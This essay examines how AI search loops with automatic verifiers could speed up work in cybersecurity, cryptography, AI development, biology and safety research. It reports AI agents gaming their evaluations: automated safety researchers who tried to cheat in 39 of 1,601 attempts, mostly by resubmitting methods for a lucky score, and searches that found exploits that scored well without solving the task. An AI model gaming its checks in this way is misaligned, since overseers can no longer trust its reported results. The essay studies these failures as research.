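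A search loop could find software flaws faster than people can fix them, partly because a repair is harder to check than a crash. Rerunning the program can show that the crash is gone, but not that everything else still works. Even after a fix is released, the flaw remains on every machine whose owner hasn't installed it.

In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The companies also wrote that AI gives defenders new ways to repair weaknesses that have "accumulated for years" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). Their letter is a forecast by companies that sell the models, so it is weaker evidence than a count of actual attacks.

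Many flaws in older software were still there after people had had years to look for them. Language models added a great deal of cheap, persistent searching. Competent people could probably have found most of the recorded flaws with enough time, so a sceptic can deny that any particular one depended on AI, but that argument about risk is only about novelty and leaves out the added searching.

### Cryptography

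Some attacks on cryptography have an even better check than whether a program crashes. If an attack is meant to recover secret keys, a researcher can generate a key, run the attack and see whether it recovers that key. Researchers can also start with weakened versions of a scheme, so that a search can have some successes before it solves the full problem.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two results that researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

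The HAWK result was easier to check than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it works. The AES result is a claim that an attack is faster than earlier ones, and running the attack is not enough to settle that claim. A Lean proof would help, but experts would still have to check that the formal theorem states the right claim.

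In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while separately testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. The weaknesses are as old as the methods. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

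The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and they don't name an algorithm. We therefore can't tell from their statement whether the researchers used a search loop, what they used as the check, or how much the models did without help. "Testing unreleased models" could describe a single prompt or months of joint work with cryptographers. It would be a mistake to count this as a success for verifiers in particular.

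It is still the strongest evidence so far against the risk version. Specialists have good reasons to look for such weaknesses but had not published these, and two companies separately found some in recent months, though the statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. Nobody has been harmed, and the defenders found the weaknesses first. But the companies have also brought forward their own systems' switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they would be unlikely to do that if they thought the weaknesses were unimportant. They also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

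### AI development

Faster AI development could increase risk indirectly, by leaving less time to deal with the problems of each new model. Much of the development work suits a search loop, since a program can measure how long code takes to run.

Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that Google was already using several of AlphaEvolve's results. A rule for assigning jobs in its data centres had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the change went into the design of an upcoming AI chip after engineers verified that the circuit still worked. Another result sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the training time by 1%.

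The 23% speedup cut total training time by only 1% because the operation was a small part of training. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the old speed, the operation originally took about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only 5%. Halving the total would take 69 successive savings of 1% each. The larger benefit may be in people's time, because work on such operations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

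These gains helped to train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so they are a small case of AI improving its successors. But in October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

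A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to improve later versions of itself, was a significant factor in the lab's stronger position, according to Faridi (2026), *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*. The two accounts may be compatible, since the lab released more models in between, and AI could be an important input to progress that would otherwise have slowed down. If they conflict, the report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the remarks were a general comment from an executive with a product to promote.

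In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the ability to choose good experiments, which is one ingredient of such a speed-up. A model or a human expert described experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert on each task to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty around the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' advantage in computing has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

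Final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The time models need to reach a given result is falling much faster than their final scores are rising. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback and a continuous score, conditions that favour a search loop. Putting their trend into an existing forecasting model would raise its estimated probability of runaway progress through better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%, but they call this substitution naive. It assumes that eight short tasks represent research at the leading companies, where an experiment can take far longer than 40 hours on one chip.

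### Biology, persuasion and strategy

Experiments with living material are usually slow, and their results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks and notes that daily lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong or that someone made a mistake in the lab. Experiments are therefore imperfect verifiers that sometimes reject right candidates as well as accept wrong ones, and each attempt to find out which has happened may take another week.

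Only some effects of persuasive writing can be measured quickly. A website can count clicks within minutes, so a search loop could probably find headlines that attract more of them. But clicks are a poor measure of whether someone has changed their mind, let alone whether they will act differently next year. A search that maximised clicks could score highly without persuading anyone, just as the search that produced a nearly empty transaction schedule scored highly without doing its task.

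Strategy is even harder to verify, because a government or company can try a long-term plan only once and can't compare the results with those of a different plan under the same conditions. Rivals also respond to the plan. War games and market simulations allow repeated trials, but their results depend on how well they represent the people involved.

Research in the social sciences has some of the same difficulty, and the evidence there is uneven. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had models write over 90,000 proposals from the literature available up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers in four areas of computing published in 2026. The models also fell well short in this test, but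 with almost the opposite weakness. They were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it pursues. *IdeaTaste* measures resemblance to what people did, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against a model.

### Ten measurable failures and 92 research proposals

Two studies published in August 2026 show how much checkability matters within one field, AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests measure, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

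Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, receive the new model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and try again. All five could see one another's results. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

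Raising a benchmark from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. These rules made the score harder to game, and a further benchmark that the agents never saw tested whether the improvement was real.

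The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on the unseen benchmarks, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. The study is therefore poor evidence that the agents have better ideas than people, but much better evidence that testing and revising ideas against a good check can outdo expert judgement without one. In another comparison, starting the agents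 from a researcher's idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction.

The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a part of safety research that has no automatic check. For each of 92 pairs of model-written research proposals, a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

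The rerun suggests that progress elsewhere hasn't carried over to this task. It doesn't show that models are getting worse, because with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The answers counted as correct are only human preferences, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement only after filtering out many uncertain judgements. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

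The two studies differ in more than the quality of the check, since one tests repeated attempts at a task and the other tests a single judgement. Still, the pattern fits the conditions for a search loop well. Chen and colleagues worry that failures that appear only during days of work will take many long runs to observe, so safety research may improve more slowly than AI capability, where feedback is easier to get. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends building more safety tasks with easily verified scores, but accepts that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

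### Harm that no verifier covers

Sceptics still have a good argument, because causing serious harm usually takes several steps and a verifier may cover only one of them. A verifier that confirms a flaw in a program, for example, may not test whether an attacker could use it against a defended organisation without being stopped.

Suppose an attack has four steps and an attacker manages each of them one time in ten. The attack then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a search loop makes one step certain, the chance rises to one in 1,000, and improving the loop cannot raise it further. For a skilled attacker who manages three of the steps nine times in ten each, but the fourth only one time in ten, making the fourth step certain raises the chance of success from 7% to 73%. The need to complete several steps therefore limits the risk from amateurs with AI much more than the risk from capable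 groups that lack one discovery.

Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, which fits the defence because it suggests that finding flaws was not the only thing holding them back. The performance of current models on ordinary work, where much of the task has no clear score, also fits the defence. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Neither finding is evidence about a skilled group that uses a model for one step and does the rest itself.

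A different reply is that computers can check a growing range of things. Where there is no exact test, a score could come from a learned judge, which is a model that rates candidates, or from a simulator, which predicts what would happen if someone tried them.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a further experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The score came from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. A simulation was therefore good enough to guide a search for something as loosely defined as good behaviour. However, the search maximised the same kind of score that was used to measure its success,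 so part of the gain may not carry over to real use.

OpenAI is testing whether models can replace some experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results, so the model can't have read them. The design is sensible, but the sample is very small. Tossing a coin would get 14 or more of the 21 right about one time in ten. Another test has the model invent methods for predicting biological measurements and checks them on results the model hasn't seen. Models that did well at this could help build the simulators that later searches use.

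The near-chance scores on *TASTE* are evidence against relying on learned judges, at least for research proposals, and the exploits in AlphaEvolve's runs show that a search can find ways to score well with a judge without solving the problem. This matters less when a real check follows. If a predictor raises the share of promising candidates from 1% to 10%, a laboratory needs about ten experiments per success instead of 100, and the experiments still expose the predictor's mistakes. Similarly, in AlphaProof Nexus a model ranks the unfinished proofs, but Lean does the final check. A long-term strategy has no equivalent check, so the judge's errors would end up in the plan.
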